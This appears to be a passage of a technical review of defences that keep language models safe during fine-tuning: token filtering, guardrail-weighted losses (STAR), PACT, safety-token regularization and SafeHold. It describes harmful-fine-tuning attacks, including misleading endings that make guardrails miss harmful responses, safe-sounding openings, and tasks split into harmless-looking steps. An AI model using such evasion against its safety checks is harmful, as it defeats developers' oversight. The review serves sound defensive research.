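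In 521-million-parameter models, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering did for the same damage to medicine, across the range of filtering levels tested. The advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only 1/7000 of the computing power to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The token classifier was less accurate on its own test than the document classifier was on its test, so better labels don't explain the result.

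Rathi and Radford found that the medical knowledge was harder to restore by fine-tuning after removal than after masking. Restoring it took 13 times as many training tokens after removal as after RMU, a method that makes a finished model unlearn a subject, and 3 times as many after masking as after RMU. A masked word still appears in the input, so a model can learn something about it by using it to predict nearby words. TOSS and TAME also leave their masked words in the input.

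Removal even made refusals easier to teach. After training to refuse medical questions, the removal model refused about twice as many as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The masked model refused slightly fewer medical questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model had trouble telling medical questions from ordinary requests and refused many of both.

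These experiments make the argument for token-level selection more credible, but they address an easier problem. A model trained from scratch can't use medical knowledge it never acquired, whereas a chat model already has the knowledge its refusals are meant to withhold. Medical text is also easier to recognise than text that will weaken a refusal. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier uses tokens about medicine as a stand-in for tokens that teach it. Subject matter would have been a poor stand-in for the bad medical advice that Masud and Parvez studied, because few of the tokens that fine-tuning had raised the most were medical vocabulary.

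## Weighting each part of a response with a safety classifier

Rathi and Radford had to train their own token classifier, but many companies already run a safety classifier that could do a similar job. These classifiers, called guardrail models, label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, usually after reading all of it. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses a guardrail model to score each training response a few tokens at a time. The model being fine-tuned trains almost normally on parts that score as safe, and the loss keeps it close to the original model on parts that score as harmful. This method, called dynamic safety shaping, doesn't require the two specially trained reference models that TOSS does.

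### Dropping every flagged response

The simplest way to use a guardrail is to run it on each complete response and drop the ones it labels unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this rejection sampling and use it as the baseline for their method. They tested it by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on PureBad, a dataset in which every response is harmful. The table gives safety scores, the percentage of responses to harmful test prompts that GPT-4o judged safe.

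| Training on PureBad | Harmful responses missed | HEx-PHI safety | AdvBench safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 75.45% | 90.19% |
| All responses | – | 4.85% | 3.27% |
| Filtered by Granite Guardian 2B | 3% | 56.36% | 79.23% |
| Filtered by Llama Guard 3 8B | 18% | 40.61% | 56.35% |
| Granite filter, misleading text added | 34% | 3.63% | 14.81% |
| Llama Guard filter, misleading text added | 22% | 19.09% | 26.92% |

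Filtering with the more accurate guardrail, which missed 3% of the harmful responses, raised the AdvBench score from 3.27% to 79.23%. With a guardrail that missed 18%, the score was only 56.35%. An attacker can also make a guardrail miss more harmful responses by ending each one with text that makes the whole response look harmless. With such text added to every response in PureBad, the Granite-filtered model scored 14.81%.

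The added text raised Llama Guard's miss rate only from 18% to 22%, yet the AdvBench score fell by more than half, so the miss rate doesn't fully explain the drop. Which responses the classifier misses may also matter, and some of the difference may be chance, since the paper gives one result per setting.

### The STAR score

A guardrail gives its verdict by predicting a token, "safe" or "unsafe", and each has a logit, the raw score that goes into the softmax. Peng and colleagues divide a response into chunks, usually of five tokens. For each chunk, they feed the guardrail the prompt and the response up to the end of that chunk. With a for the "safe" logit and b for the "unsafe" one, the chunk's score is

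s = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

The score is called STAR, for Safety Trajectory Assessment of Response. It is 0.95 if the classifier's "safe" logit is 3 higher than its "unsafe" logit, and 0.05 if the "safe" logit is 3 lower.

The average score stayed near 1 throughout GSM8K solutions and near 0 throughout PureBad responses. When the harmful responses ended with misleading text, the score rose only near the end. Such text does less damage here than under rejection sampling because the harmful chunks before it have already received low scores.

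### The loss

As before, pₜ is the trained model's probability for the t-th target token. KLₜ is the KL divergence of the trained model's next-token distribution from the original model's at that position. For chunks k with scores sₖ, the loss is

L = Σₖ Σₜ [ sₖ · (−log pₜ) + (1 − sₖ) · λ · KLₜ ]

where the inner sum covers the tokens in chunk k. The first term is ordinary imitation of the training text, and the second pulls the model back towards the original. λ sets the strength of that pull. Here are two chunks with λ = 1:

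| | Chunk that looks safe | Chunk that looks harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Imitation loss | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| KL divergence | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Imitation term | 0.95 × 1.0 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.10 |
| KL term | 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 |
| Total | 0.96 | 0.58 |

Imitation makes up 99% of the loss on the first chunk, while the KL term makes up 83% on the second.

At the start of training, the KL term is zero, so the model is pulled only weakly toward imitating the harmful chunk. The KL term's opposing pull grows as the model moves away from the original. Suppose the original model gives a harmful token a probability of 0.001, and λ is 0.5, the value in the main experiments. For that token alone, the loss is lowest at a probability of about 0.03 if the guardrail's score is 0.05, and at about 0.32 if the score is 0.5. The model can therefore learn a good deal of harmful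 behavior from chunks the guardrail scores near 0.5.

The constrained loss for early tokens also limits how far fine-tuning can shift the model's prediction for each token, but it sets that limit by the token's position rather than its content.

The KL term also makes some use of harmful examples. At the first position after a harmful request, it trains the new model to keep the original model's high probability of refusing. Rejection sampling loses this training signal because it discards the response.

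### What the harmfulness bound proves

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how harmful the trained model can become. If Harm is the expected share of harmful responses, then

Harm(trained) ≤ Harm(original) + √(2ε) + δ

Here ε is the KL divergence between the two models over whole responses, averaged over prompts, and δ is the guardrail's miss rate on the kind of harmful chunk it misses most often.

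The main step is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that two distributions with a small KL divergence give any event similar probabilities. It limits the increase in the probability of a harmful response to √(ε/2). This bound is already tighter than the theorem's, and it doesn't involve a guardrail, so it holds for any model that stays close to the original, however a developer trained it.

Showing that this loss keeps ε small is harder. The paper bounds ε by dividing the loss by λ times the smallest value of 1 − s, so a single chunk with a score near 1 makes the bound useless. Nearly every GSM8K chunk has such a score. The loss also measures divergence on the user's training responses, whereas ε concerns responses that the trained model writes.

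Even with a known ε, the bound is loose because the divergence adds up over a response. An average of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives ε = 2, so √(2ε) = 2, which would allow harm to rise by 200 percentage points. The tighter version would allow a rise of 100 points, so neither version restricts the increase.

Finally, the proof's guardrail term assumes that every harmful response contains at least one harmful chunk, which isn't true of some of the most damaging training data.

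### Results against rejection sampling

The main comparisons on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct cover four situations. The training data is either all PureBad or mostly GSM8K, and the company either has or lacks trusted examples of safe replies to add. Both methods use Granite Guardian 2B.

| Training data | Safe examples added | Method | HEx-PHI safety | AdvBench safety | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
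| All harmful | No | Rejection sampling | 56.36% | 79.23% | – |
| All harmful | No | Dynamic shaping | 72.12% | 89.42% | – |
| All harmful | Yes | Rejection sampling | 91.52% | 99.23% | – |
| All harmful | Yes | Dynamic shaping | 93.03% | 99.62% | – |
| GSM8K, 5% harmful | No | Rejection sampling | 41.82% | 55.19% | 34.65% |
| GSM8K, 5% harmful | No | Dynamic shaping | 85.45% | 95.00% | 36.39% |
| GSM8K and harmful, 9:1 | Yes | Rejection sampling | 83.33% | 94.23% | 35.56% |
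| GSM8K and harmful, 9:1 | Yes | Dynamic shaping | 86.06% | 97.50% | 35.10% |

The paper's headline gain of 20.41%, which comes from the first pair of rows, is the average of two relative improvements over rejection sampling, 27.96% on HEx-PHI and 12.86% on AdvBench. In percentage points, the gains are 15.76 and 10.19. But PureBad contains nothing worth learning, so a company could score slightly better on both tests by returning the original model unchanged.

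The GSM8K test without safe examples is more informative. Dynamic shaping beat rejection sampling by about 40 points on each safety test, and the model solved slightly more maths problems. Peng and colleagues chose λ = 0.5 using the same test, which inflates the result slightly. With the worst of the four values they tried, the model still scored 82.12% on AdvBench, compared with 55.19% for rejection sampling.

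Dynamic shaping loses most of its advantage when the company already has safe examples. Rejection sampling with those examples came within about 3 points of dynamic shaping on every safety test.

These comparisons also change two things at once. Dynamic shaping scores responses in smaller pieces, and it applies a KL penalty to harmful text that rejection sampling would drop. The comparisons lack a control that gives each whole response a single score and applies the same KL penalty to flagged responses. The tests of chunk size suggest that scoring in very small chunks isn't the main factor. On PureBad with misleading endings and λ = 1, AdvBench safety was 86.92% with one-token chunks and 81.54% with 15-token chunks, compared with 14.81% for rejection sampling. But even with 15-token chunks, the classifier can score the harmful text before it sees the misleading ending, whereas a single score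 would always include the ending.

### Other models, guardrails and data

The team repeated the PureBad test on six chat models from Meta, Google, IBM and Alibaba, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B-Chat kept its original AdvBench score of 99.81%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became safer, with its score rising from 73.65% to 86.15%.

That rise is odd, because nothing in the loss rewards a model for being safer than the original. Over-refusal could explain it, but the experiments don't measure that. The general capability tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, are multiple-choice and wouldn't reveal it. The 1B model's MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 47.54% to 47.34%.

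Dynamic shaping worked well even with a less accurate guardrail. Llama Guard 3 8B missed the most PureBad responses of the four guardrails tested, yet using it gave the best safety scores, 75.45% on HEx-PHI and 90.19% on AdvBench, the same as the original model's. The paper still says that safety falls as the guardrail misses more, and it contrasts a drop of 3.84 points for dynamic shaping with one of 22.88 for rejection sampling. But the 3.84-point drop is between two Granite guardrails that both missed 3%, so it doesn't measure the effect of more misses.

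AdvBench safety was between 98% and 100% when 0% to 80% of the data was harmful, and 89.42% when all of it was. But the result at 80% is identical to the one for PureBad with trusted safe examples, so the non-harmful data in this series was probably safety data. If so, the series shows how well safe examples work and gives little evidence about ordinary customer data with varying amounts of harm.

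The method also worked when harmful responses began with a safe-sounding opening, scoring 91.92% on AdvBench. The constrained loss for early tokens scored 0.96% in the same test, because the harm started after the five tokens it protects most strongly.

Scoring small datasets is fairly quick. On eight A40 processors, Granite Guardian 2B took 0.25 minutes to score 100 GSM8K examples in five-token chunks and 1.20 minutes in one-token chunks. At the five-token rate, 100,000 examples of that length would take about four hours. The 8B version took roughly two and a half times as long, and longer responses need more calls to the guardrail.

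### A less favourable independent test

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, used dynamic shaping as a baseline for their own method. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with LoRA on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The main task was SST2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They measured harm with Llama Guard 3, and lower numbers in the harm columns are better.

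| Model | Harm: ordinary training | Harm: dynamic shaping | SST2 accuracy: ordinary | SST2 accuracy: dynamic shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.4% | 1.2% | 92.4% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.4% | 0.5% | 92.8% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.2% | 1.6% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4% | 7.4% | 95.2% | 60.8% |

Dynamic shaping made all four models safer but less accurate, and Mistral's loss of accuracy was severe. Llama 3.1 scored only 84.8% on SST2 with dynamic shaping even when the training data was clean, so harmful examples don't explain the loss. On GSM8K, dynamic shaping did slightly better than ordinary training, 73.7% to 72.1%. One possible reason for the difference is that an SST2 answer is a single word, so one low safety score reduces the weight of the whole example, and the violent or crude language common in film reviews could lower that score. A company using this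 method should check the safety scores on its own harmless data before training.

### Harm that no single chunk shows

A chunk's score depends only on the text up to the end of that chunk. If a response of ten equal chunks becomes recognisably harmful only in the last one, the first nine might score 0.95 and the last 0.05. The average imitation weight would then be 0.86, so the model would learn most of the response at nearly full strength. Rejection sampling could do better, because the guardrail would evaluate the complete text and might drop all of it.

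*AgentHazard* (2026), a test of AI agents, splits harmful computer tasks into steps that look harmless individually. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 4% of the tasks when given only the first step and 27% when given all the steps. These inputs are instructions to agents, not training responses, but the results give an idea of how much a guardrail could miss when only the combination is harmful.

The guardrail classifies the text already written, though Peng and colleagues describe STAR as an estimate of whether a response will stay safe if it continues. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a guardrail to forecast the harmfulness of a response from its unfinished text. They sampled 16 continuations of each unfinished response from four models and used the average harmfulness of the results as the training target. A sentence that introduces bomb-making instructions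 can therefore get a high risk score before any instructions appear.

Fine-tuning has an easier solution because the rest of the response is already in the dataset. A guardrail could read the whole response before scoring the early chunks, as Rathi and Radford's classifier used the text on both sides of a token. A simpler version would cap every chunk's score at the score for the complete response, though the individual chunk scores would still have to apply when an attacker adds a misleading ending.

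Some data would pass even if the classifier read the whole response perfectly. Reddy and colleagues point out that no single example in the insecure-code experiments on emergent misalignment contains generally harmful content. If every chunk scores near 1, dynamic shaping is the same as ordinary fine-tuning. A classifier may catch bad advice more easily when the mistakes are obvious, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

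The same applies to the harmless-looking examples that weaken refusals. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that filters such as Llama Guard look for clearly harmful content and aren't designed to find these examples.

### Mistakes the guardrail repeats

Guardrails usually learn from complete responses, so they can make errors on unfinished ones. But *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety*, a 2026 study of partial generation, found that most of the signal comes early in a response. After reading a third of a response, guardrails trained only on complete responses kept about 85–95% of their accuracy, measured by AUPRC.

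Other tests found many false alarms. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7B classifier on responses as they grew. The classifier correctly labelled 93% of harmless responses when given the whole text, but only 63% when applied piece by piece. The paper's own streaming monitor can also label tokens for training. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 59% of the safe responses in its StreamSafe test at some point, though only 10% of those in BeaverTails. Under dynamic shaping, a false alarm mainly slows learning. Misses are more dangerous, and *SentGuard* also found that Llama Guard caught only 70% of unsafe WildGuardTest responses within six sentences.

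Finer scoring helps with a guardrail's misses when they are scattered at random, but not when they are concentrated in certain topics. Suppose a guardrail misses 18% of harmful chunks at random. In a harmful response of ten chunks, about eight would still get low scores, so the model would almost never train on a complete harmful answer. If the guardrail instead misses everything on certain topics, and those topics make up 18% of the harmful data, the model would train on all of those answers at full weight, and rejection sampling would fail to filter out the same ones.

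A safety classifier can make a consistent error by judging the request and ignoring the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tries to prevent this by training on harmful and harmless answers that share topics and vocabulary. In the partial-generation study, at least 93% of responses to prompts labelled malicious were safe, so judging a response by its prompt would be very misleading. A classifier with this fault would give low scores to good refusals, which does little damage because the loss then keeps the model near the original. It would also give high scores to harmful answers to innocent questions, and the model would learn those answers.

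Overconfidence makes such errors worse, because a wrong score of 0.99 gives the model far more freedom than a wrong score of 0.6. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that nine guardrails tended to be overconfident and that their confidence was especially unreliable under jailbreak attacks. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, reduced the problem and would be easy to add to STAR. It can move a wrong score closer to 0.5 but not past it, so it would shrink a consistent error without correcting it.

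## Keeping refusal words likely during fine-tuning

The methods described so far decide how to treat each token in the training text. Another group picks a few tokens that an aligned model uses when it refuses, such as "cannot", and discourages drops in their probability during fine-tuning, whatever the training text contains at that position. The developer doesn't need to label any training data, and the rest of the vocabulary can adapt to the new task.

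One such method is PACT (Preserving safety Alignment via Constrained Tokens), which *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* presented at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2026.

### Finding the safety tokens

PACT compares a safety-aligned model with the base model it came from. For Qwen2.5-7B, this took four steps:

1. The aligned model answered harmful questions from WildJailbreak.
2. Both models read those answers, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave to every vocabulary entry at every position.
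3. They subtracted one from the other and averaged over all positions and answers, which gives each entry v a score d(v) = average of [ p(aligned) − p(base) ].
4. They kept the 50 entries with the highest scores and called them safety tokens.

The top ten tokens for Qwen were "I", "'m", a comma, "or", "Such", "provide", "can", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". For Llama-3.1-8B, they included "can", "I", "'t", "request", "fulfill" and the end-of-turn marker.

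Few of these are refusal words by themselves. The comparison uses only harmful questions, so it can't separate the wording of refusals from a chat model's general style, which also differs from a base model's. Scoring the tokens on harmless questions too, and subtracting those scores, would help separate them.

To test whether the 50 tokens matter, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B answer JailbreakBench prompts under two conditions. In one, they added 5 to each token's logit at every generation step. In the other, they blocked the tokens. They repeated both changes with 50 random tokens.

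| Change | ASR with safety tokens | ASR with random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 33.5% |
| Boost | 0.5% | 35.0% |
| Block | 41.5% | 34.0% |

Adding 5 to a logit multiplies the token's odds by about 148, enough to raise a probability of 1% to 60%. Boosting "I" and "cannot" this much at every word might make a model refuse everything or write nonsense, and either would count as safe. The random control is also weak, because most vocabulary entries are so unlikely that they remain very unlikely even after their odds are multiplied by 148. Common words unrelated to refusing would have been a better control.

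Blocking the tokens raised ASR by only 8 points, so the model evidently had other ways to refuse. The model tested seems to have been the base model, since the aligned version's ASR on JailbreakBench was 3.0%. The boost result therefore resembles Qi and colleagues' finding that a base model refuses when forced to start its answer with a refusal. It doesn't show how much the aligned model depends on these 50 tokens.

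### The PACT loss

PACT adds a KL term to the ordinary loss and computes it over the safety tokens only. Write q(v) for the original aligned model's probability of token v at some position, and S for the set of 50 tokens. The target at that position is

r(v) = q(v) · d(v) / Σᵤ q(u) · d(u)

where the sum runs over S. With s(v) for the trained model's probabilities restricted to the same tokens, the full loss is

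L = L(ordinary) + λ · average over positions of Σᵥ r(v) · log( r(v) / s(v) )

with λ = 3 in the main experiments.

Because of the weights d(v), this term does more than preserve the original model's probabilities. Suppose S had only two tokens, "I" with a probability of 0.3 and a weight of 0.05, and "but" with a probability of 0.1 and a weight of 0.01. "I" has 75% of their combined probability in the original model, but 94% in the target. The term is therefore already 0.12 before training starts, and it pulls the model towards favouring "I" over "but" more than the original did.

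The formula doesn't specify whether PACT rescales the trained model's probabilities so that they add up to one across the tokens in S. If it does, the term controls only the 50 tokens' relative probabilities. All 50, including "I" and "but", could fall to a hundredth of their original probabilities without changing the term. If it doesn't, the term also rewards a higher total probability for the 50 tokens at every position, including in harmless answers. In either case, the safety tokens' logits at the first four positions fell much less with PACT than with ordinary training.

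The second part of PACT deals with a problem in the reference model. When the training text is a harmful answer, the aligned model reads that answer too, and after a few harmful words it may no longer give refusal words much probability. Holding the trained model near it would then preserve very little. PACT therefore runs the reference model twice, once with the full text and once with the user's prompt hidden, and mixes the two sets of logits:

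z = (1 − c) · z(full) + c · z(prompt hidden)

PACT sets the mixing weight c by comparing how concentrated the safety-token probabilities are in the trained model and the prompt-free reference. For each model, it counts the fewest safety tokens that cover 90% of the probability within S and divides by 50. It then subtracts the reference's result from the trained model's and applies a logistic function to the difference. If the count is 10 for the trained model and 3 for the reference, the difference is 0.14 and c is 0.53.

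The value of c is meant to be high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. But the difference can only lie between −0.98 and 0.98, which keeps c between 0.27 and 0.73, so the reference is always a fairly even mixture of the two views at the start of a response. After the first N positions, c decays exponentially towards zero. Results were stable for any N from 8 to 128.

The second view removes the harmful request but keeps the part of the harmful answer already written. Hiding the prompt turned out to be the most important part of the method, though it isn't obvious why it helps so much.

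### Results on Qwen, Llama and Gemma

In the main experiments, PACT's developers trained each model with LoRA on 4,500 examples from an ordinary task and 500 harmful ones from AdvBench. The ordinary tasks were GSM8K, SST2 and AG News, which involves sorting news stories by topic. The developers found new safety tokens for each model and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

The baselines include the constrained loss that Qi and colleagues designed for the first few tokens. Two others, Safe LoRA and AsFT, restrict the weights. Safe LoRA corrects the update after training, while during training AsFT penalises the part of the update that points away from safety-related directions. The table gives ASR on HarmBench, with task accuracy in brackets.

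| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, SST2 | Qwen2.5-7B, AG News | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.0% (56.6%) | 7.0% (87.2%) | 7.0% (83.2%) | 9.5% (73.4%) | 16.0% (42.8%) | 0.0% (73.5%) |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 94.5% (81.7%) | 95.0% (95.9%) | 95.0% (89.9%) | 87.0% (75.6%) | 77.0% (46.4%) | 86.0% (75.7%) |
| Constrained loss | 80.0% (56.0%) | 45.5% (92.3%) | 45.5% (89.3%) | 78.5% (77.6%) | 34.5% (43.7%) | 42.5% (78.6%) |
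| Safe LoRA | 44.5% (73.7%) | 95.0% (92.6%) | 95.0% (91.1%) | 9.0% (72.9%) | 13.0% (39.9%) | 57.0% (78.7%) |
| AsFT | 48.0% (80.5%) | 93.5% (95.4%) | 70.5% (89.1%) | 95.0% (78.1%) | 7.0% (43.6%) | 87.0% (73.6%) |
| PACT | 29.5% (80.9%) | 20.5% (92.8%) | 13.5% (89.1%) | 0.0% (75.8%) | 4.0% (44.2%) | 14.5% (79.8%) |

PACT had the lowest HarmBench ASR in all six settings, and its accuracy was at most about three points below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen still became noticeably less safe with PACT. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, its ASR was four times the original model's. The ranking depends somewhat on the test. On StrongReject, AsFT and PACT tied at 9.3% for Qwen fine-tuned on GSM8K. On JailbreakBench, PACT did best in most settings, but ASR on this test peaks at around 54% even for badly damaged models, probably because half of the prompts are harmless.

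The baselines failed in different ways. Safe LoRA gave Qwen no protection on SST2 or AG News. On Llama-3.1-8B it preserved safety but kept the model from learning anything about GSM8K. AsFT worked well on the 1B Llama model but left the 8B one with a higher ASR than ordinary fine-tuning. The constrained loss did badly on Llama-3.1-8B, although it had protected Llama 2 well in Qi and colleagues' tests.

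An independent comparison suggests that some of these failures come from the settings. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) tested Safe LoRA and AsFT on three models with three seeds each, using 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. Safety did not collapse with either method. With GSM8K as the task, Qwen-3.5-4B gave harmful answers to 35.8% of requests after Safe LoRA and 34.8% after AsFT, compared with 35.0% before fine-tuning and 63.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its accuracy was only about 14% with either method, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A method that restricts the weights can fail by restricting them too little or too much. PACT's comparison shows mostly the first kind of failure, and it would be more convincing if each baseline were tested at several strengths.

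PACT's lead over some other baselines was smaller. On AG News with Llama-3.1-8B, SafeGrad, which adjusts task gradients that conflict with a safety gradient, reached 87.2% accuracy, with ASRs of 9.0% on HarmBench and 1.3% on StrongReject. PACT reached 87.8% accuracy, with ASRs of 1.0% and 2.6%. Adding 500 safe examples to the training data left the HarmBench ASR at 84.5%.

PACT also kept ASR low as the share of harmful data grew. With Qwen on AG News, HarmBench ASR was 9.0% when 5% of the data was harmful and 11.0% when 30% was. With no harmful data, ordinary fine-tuning raised ASR only from 7.0% to 8.0%, so there was little to prevent. PACT lowered it to 6.0% but reduced accuracy by 2.3 points. Training with PACT took 1.6 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and used 1.8 times as much memory.

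None of PACT's experiments measured over-refusal. This is a serious omission because PACT deliberately makes refusal words likely and sometimes makes models refuse more than they did originally. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 9.5% of HarmBench requests before fine-tuning and with none after PACT. The model might be safer, or it might now refuse harmless requests as well. Accuracy on maths problems and news topics wouldn't reveal the difference.

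### Does choosing the tokens make the difference?

The developers also added PACT's parts one at a time, on AG News with 10% harmful data. Each row includes the parts from all the rows above it.

| Version | Accuracy | StrongReject ASR | HarmBench ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 36.7% | 73.0% |
| KL over safety tokens only | 88.5% | 25.9% | 69.0% |
| + weights d(v) | 89.2% | 18.9% | 51.5% |
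| + prompt-free reference | 88.7% | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| + decay with position | 89.1% | 5.8% | 13.5% |

Restricting the KL term to 50 tokens lowered HarmBench ASR by only 4 points, while the prompt-free reference lowered it by 41. All the HarmBench figures are multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 test prompts, and with that many a 4-point difference could easily be chance. On StrongReject, the two drops were similar, at 11 points for the restriction and 12 for the prompt-free reference.

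The experiment did not test a whole-vocabulary KL term with the prompt-free reference. If that also brought ASR down to around 10%, there would be little reason to choose tokens. A larger λ might also improve the result in the first row. The PACT paper argues that a strong KL term over the whole vocabulary keeps a model from learning its task, but accuracy in this experiment was within a point of ordinary fine-tuning, so there was room to make the term stronger.

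Whether a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary interferes with learning depends on the task. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments, it stopped the model from learning arithmetic with the operators swapped. But on questions in Faroese, which the original model couldn't answer at all, their model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

The exact set of tokens also seems to matter little. PACT's safety was fairly stable whether it constrained 50 tokens or 1,600. Its developers used random tokens as a control when changing the model's output, but didn't train a model with random tokens in the KL term. Another team ran this kind of training control on a simpler method.

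### Holding three words in place

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, skip the comparison of models and take their tokens from the stock phrases that aligned models use to refuse. They chose "I", "cannot" and "can't". Their method, safety token regularization, penalises any change in the logits of these tokens, at every position:

L = L(ordinary) + λ · (1/N) · Σₜ Σₖ ( ℓₜₖ(original) − ℓₜₖ(trained) )²

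Here ℓₜₖ is the logit of safety token k at position t. The penalty doesn't require a second model in memory, because switching off LoRA's added matrices recovers the original model. The penalty made each training step about a third slower.

The table gives the share of harmful responses after training on either Alpaca, a harmless dataset, or PureBad, an entirely harmful one. The Alpaca figures are for LoRA with r = 32.

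| Method | Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | Llama 2 7B, PureBad | Llama 3 8B, PureBad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 12.7% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 31.7% | 14.5% | 62.3% | 47.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 14.5% | 6.7% | – | – |
| SaLoRA | 4.4% | 1.4% | – | – |
| Holding "I" | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| Holding "cannot" | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 7.7% |

Keeping a single refusal word likely was enough to keep both models about as safe as they were before fine-tuning. When both "I" and "cannot" were kept likely, Llama 3 gave harmful responses 4.0% of the time after fine-tuning on PureBad, well below the original model's rate. The loss on held-out Alpaca examples rose only slightly, from 0.79 with ordinary LoRA to between 0.80 and 0.81.

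This is surprising, because keeping a word's logit fixed doesn't keep the word likely. Suppose "I" has a logit of 10, "Sure" has a logit of 5, and all other words have negligible probability. "I" then has a probability of 99.3%. If fine-tuning raises "Sure" to 15 and leaves "I" at 10, the probability of "I" drops to 0.7%, but the penalty is still zero.

A better explanation may be that the penalty restricts the whole model. A logit is a weighted sum of the model's final activations, so fixing one logit at every position limits how those activations can change. If so, almost any token should help. Bach and Tran found that random tokens did improve Llama 2's safety after Alpaca training. They suggest that preserving token-level information from the original model may be useful in itself, but say the mechanism is uncertain.

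The method's results on ordinary tasks also seem to come from a general restraint on training. After training on commonsense questions with r = 32, ordinary LoRA averaged 50.8% on eight tests, while the model with safety token regularization averaged 67.5%. At r = 16, where ordinary LoRA was stable, the difference was only one point. The larger gain at r = 32 probably came from preventing unstable training, since penalising changes to refusal words shouldn't improve commonsense reasoning.

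Bach and Tran set λ higher for high-risk datasets and lower for harmless ones, but a fine-tuning service could do this only if it already knew which customers had sent harmful data. They also didn't test whether their fine-tuned models refuse harmless requests.

Choosing "I" has a weakness, because harmful answers can start with it too. *GradShield* (2026), which filters harmful examples using a direction associated with safety, tested this by starting every harmful training answer with "I can help with this." ASR was 100% without a defence and 7% with the filter, compared with 4% before fine-tuning. So a safety signal can be more than a preference for the word "I", at least in that method. PACT passed a similar test, in which a fixed apology and refusal came before each harmful text. Its HarmBench ASR was 5.5%, compared with 95.0% for ordinary fine-tuning.

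### Training the whole refusal

A model can also start to refuse and then comply. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 harmful programming examples and gave it 110 requests from HarmBench. For 32 of them, the model assigned at least 90% probability to opening with a refusal, but it went on to write harmful content for 22 of those 32. Base models in Qi and colleagues' experiments nearly always continued a refusal once they had begun one, so harmful fine-tuning can evidently stop a model from completing refusals that it still begins.

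Their method, SafeHold, therefore protects both the opening and the rest of the refusal. It doesn't constrain the customer's data at all. The provider instead keeps eight harmful prompts and one two-sentence refusal, beginning "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and adds two terms to every update:

L = L(customer data) + 0.6 · L(anchor) + 1.0 · L(path)

**Decision-boundary anchoring** is a KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, but only at the first position of the response. With pᵢ for the trained model's distribution after prompt i and qᵢ for the original model's,

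L(anchor) = (1/8) · Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ qᵢ)

**Refusal-path reinforcement** is the ordinary loss on every token of the fixed refusal, averaged over its tokens and the eight prompts:

L(path) = −average of log p( refusal token | prompt, earlier refusal tokens )

Tian and colleagues tested SafeHold on five models that can write code, including versions of Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral. The customer data consisted of 300 general examples, all harmful, and training made two passes over them. The main tests used three sets of requests for malicious code. The provider's prompts have to be independent of the customer's data because harmful training data on one subject can weaken refusals on another. In a separate experiment, general harmful data weakened refusals of malicious-code requests even more than harmful code did.

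The table averages over the five models. HumanEval is a test of ordinary programming.

| Training | ASR on malicious code | Refusal of harmless XSTest prompts | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful data only | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| + anchoring | 71.9% | 13.6% | 36.7% |
| + anchoring and first refusal token | 61.7% | 4.9% | 41.7% |
| + whole refusal, no anchoring | 43.3% | 5.8% | 40.7% |
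| + anchoring and whole refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

With anchoring, training on only the first refusal token left ASR at 61.7%, while training on the whole refusal lowered it to 23.1%, so the later tokens matter. Lyu and colleagues' analysis implies that a model normally learns very little from the later tokens of a refusal because it can already predict them. After harmful fine-tuning, a refusal opening leads less reliably to a refusal, which would make those tokens informative again.

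However, most of SafeHold's 72-point reduction in ASR comes from a whole-response method. Ordinary training on eight complete refusals, repeated at every update (fifth row), accounts for 52 points. Anchoring, the more selective part, accounts for the other 20.

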